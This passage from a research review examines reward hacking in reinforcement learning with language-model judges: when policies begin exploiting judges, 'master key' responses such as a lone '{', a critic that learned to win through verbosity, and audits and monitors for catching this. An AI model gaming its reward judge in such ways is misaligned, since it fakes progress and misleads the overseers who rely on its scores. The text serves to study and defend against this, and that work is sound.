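| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | 22.5 | 37.0 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 49.4 | 192 |

The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The next two rows also contradict the gap account.

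Comparisons with the same judge give mixed results. Against the 7B judge, the larger policy reached a depth of 0.5 in about half as many steps as the smaller one, as the gap account predicts, but the two reached 0.3 at almost the same time. Against the 3B judge, the larger policy was slower.

Twelve pairs can't settle the question, for three reasons. Wang calculates the gap in ability from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy:

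gap = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

With only two policies, the second term takes two values, so the gap and the AUC largely rise and fall together. The difference between their correlations with depth has a confidence interval from −0.95 to 0.00. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they share policies and judges.

The study also barely tested the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family. The 1.5B judge in the comparison was already fooled almost completely, which left little room for the smaller judge to do worse.

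Evidence from open-ended tasks leans against the gap account. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in exploitation for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under one weak judge. But Wang cites 2022 research in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after a sudden jump in ability. A comparison of two small policies could miss such a jump.

Both accounts imply that helping the judge should slow hacking, and Kenton and colleagues found that it did. They trained the policy to solve problems and, as a critic, to argue that the solutions were wrong. The judge read both the solution and the criticism before giving its verdict. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with exact checking. The critic also made the peak last for many more training steps. It needed a word limit because in early trials it learned to win by writing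 at length, exploiting the judge's verbosity bias.

### How far the predictions extend

Both prediction studies trained policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. The planted patterns are another limitation, because none of the three runs without them led to exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable of the four main judges. If the formula for onset held that far outside its range, exploitation would take about 10,000 steps to begin at an exposure of 0.03.

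But policies can discover such patterns when nobody has planted them, as 7B policies did in the collapsed run that revealed the master keys and in the runs by Huang and colleagues. The threshold of 1.92 may not apply to those runs, because it comes from one policy, batch size and learning rate. Changing the batch size multiplies every pattern's exposure by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does change what a given exposure means.

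Something similar to planting can also happen by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe six models fine-tuned on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

Two other studies suggest that exposure leaves out important factors. *SimHack* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to earlier onset. The same starting policy behaved very differently under different training settings, and onset varied even when the settings were identical. Its method therefore predicts a range of onset times for a complete training setup.

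*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests a verifier that accepts exactly one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts, and varies how many prompts share that answer. The overall false-positive rate stays the same, but sharing can suppress or amplify hacking. A developer who knows only a judge's average false-positive rate would miss this effect.

### An audit before training

The procedure used by Lyu and colleagues is cheap enough to run before most training projects:

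1. List suspect responses, including symbols, openers, claims of correctness and instructions to the judge.
2. Submit each one to the judge on several hundred problems, using the prompt and settings planned for training. Fourteen patterns on 471 problems take 6,594 calls.
3. Sample about 4,000 responses from the starting policy, on the problems it will train on, and count how often each pattern appears.
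4. Multiply the two rates, and compare each pattern's FPR with the judge's average acceptance rate.

The audit should test exact strings, because the false positive rate of a single string differed from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points.

If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, its true propensity is probably below 0.075%, which keeps its exposure under 0.2 with 256 responses per step. That was low enough to rule out exploitation in these 300-step runs, but a longer run gives the policy more chances to find the pattern. Because later patterns can take over, it would make sense to repeat the audit on saved versions of the policy during training.

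Fluent mistakes have no list of strings to test, so a developer can instead collect the policy's own answers, obtain gold labels for them and calculate the judge's AUC. Wang also looked for a better predictor among eight candidates and tested the best one on three new judges. That predictor's average error in predicted depth was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for AUC, but three judges are too few to rank the methods.

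*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) takes a similar approach with generated test cases whose correct answers are known exactly. Before training, it measures whether each faulty verifier tends to accept too much or too little, and which responses the verifier misjudges. These two measurements predicted which of four patterns of behavior a 4B policy would show in training.

### A monitor during training

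An audit can miss a flaw, so someone also has to monitor the training run. A rising reward isn't evidence of progress, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts and everything calculated from them can't distinguish hacking from improvement. If the judge accepts two different answers to a question, the record would look the same whichever one was correct. Whoever monitors the run therefore needs information about correctness from a source other than the judge.

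That information can be as simple as a rule that an answer consisting only of "{" is never correct, which is enough to catch one master key. The agent that located the planted biases in CHERRL had no gold labels, but it could apply its own knowledge of what a normal response looks like. Catching fluent mistakes requires gold labels on a sample of responses. With the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge in Wang's study, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy grew from 24 to 66 points. A hundred labeled responses at each check would reveal a change that large.

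When no exact check exists, a panel of stronger judges can regrade part of the sample. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rate as a lower bound, because they don't count a mistake if even one panel member misses it.

Automatic detectors could reduce the need for labels. The Evaluator Stress Test (2026) checks whether a score responds to changes that should not affect quality. In reinforcement learning, it reportedly catches 81.7% of hacking (its recall), and 78.4% of the cases it flags are real hacking (its precision).

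There are good reasons to doubt that a developer would get the same results with a language-model judge. In the first version of the same paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report identical figures for a different method, a set of six detectors. They tested those detectors on Atari games, simulated robots and other small environments, using 2,156 episodes labeled by experts. Two of the six compare the reward with the true objective, which a developer lacks when a judge supplies the reward.

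Precision also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are hacks. A detector with the reported figures catches 163 of them and raises 45 false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 are hacks and the detector makes errors at the same rates, it catches 16 and raises 55 false alarms, so its precision falls to 23%. Hacking is rare when it first appears, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones when an early warning is most useful.
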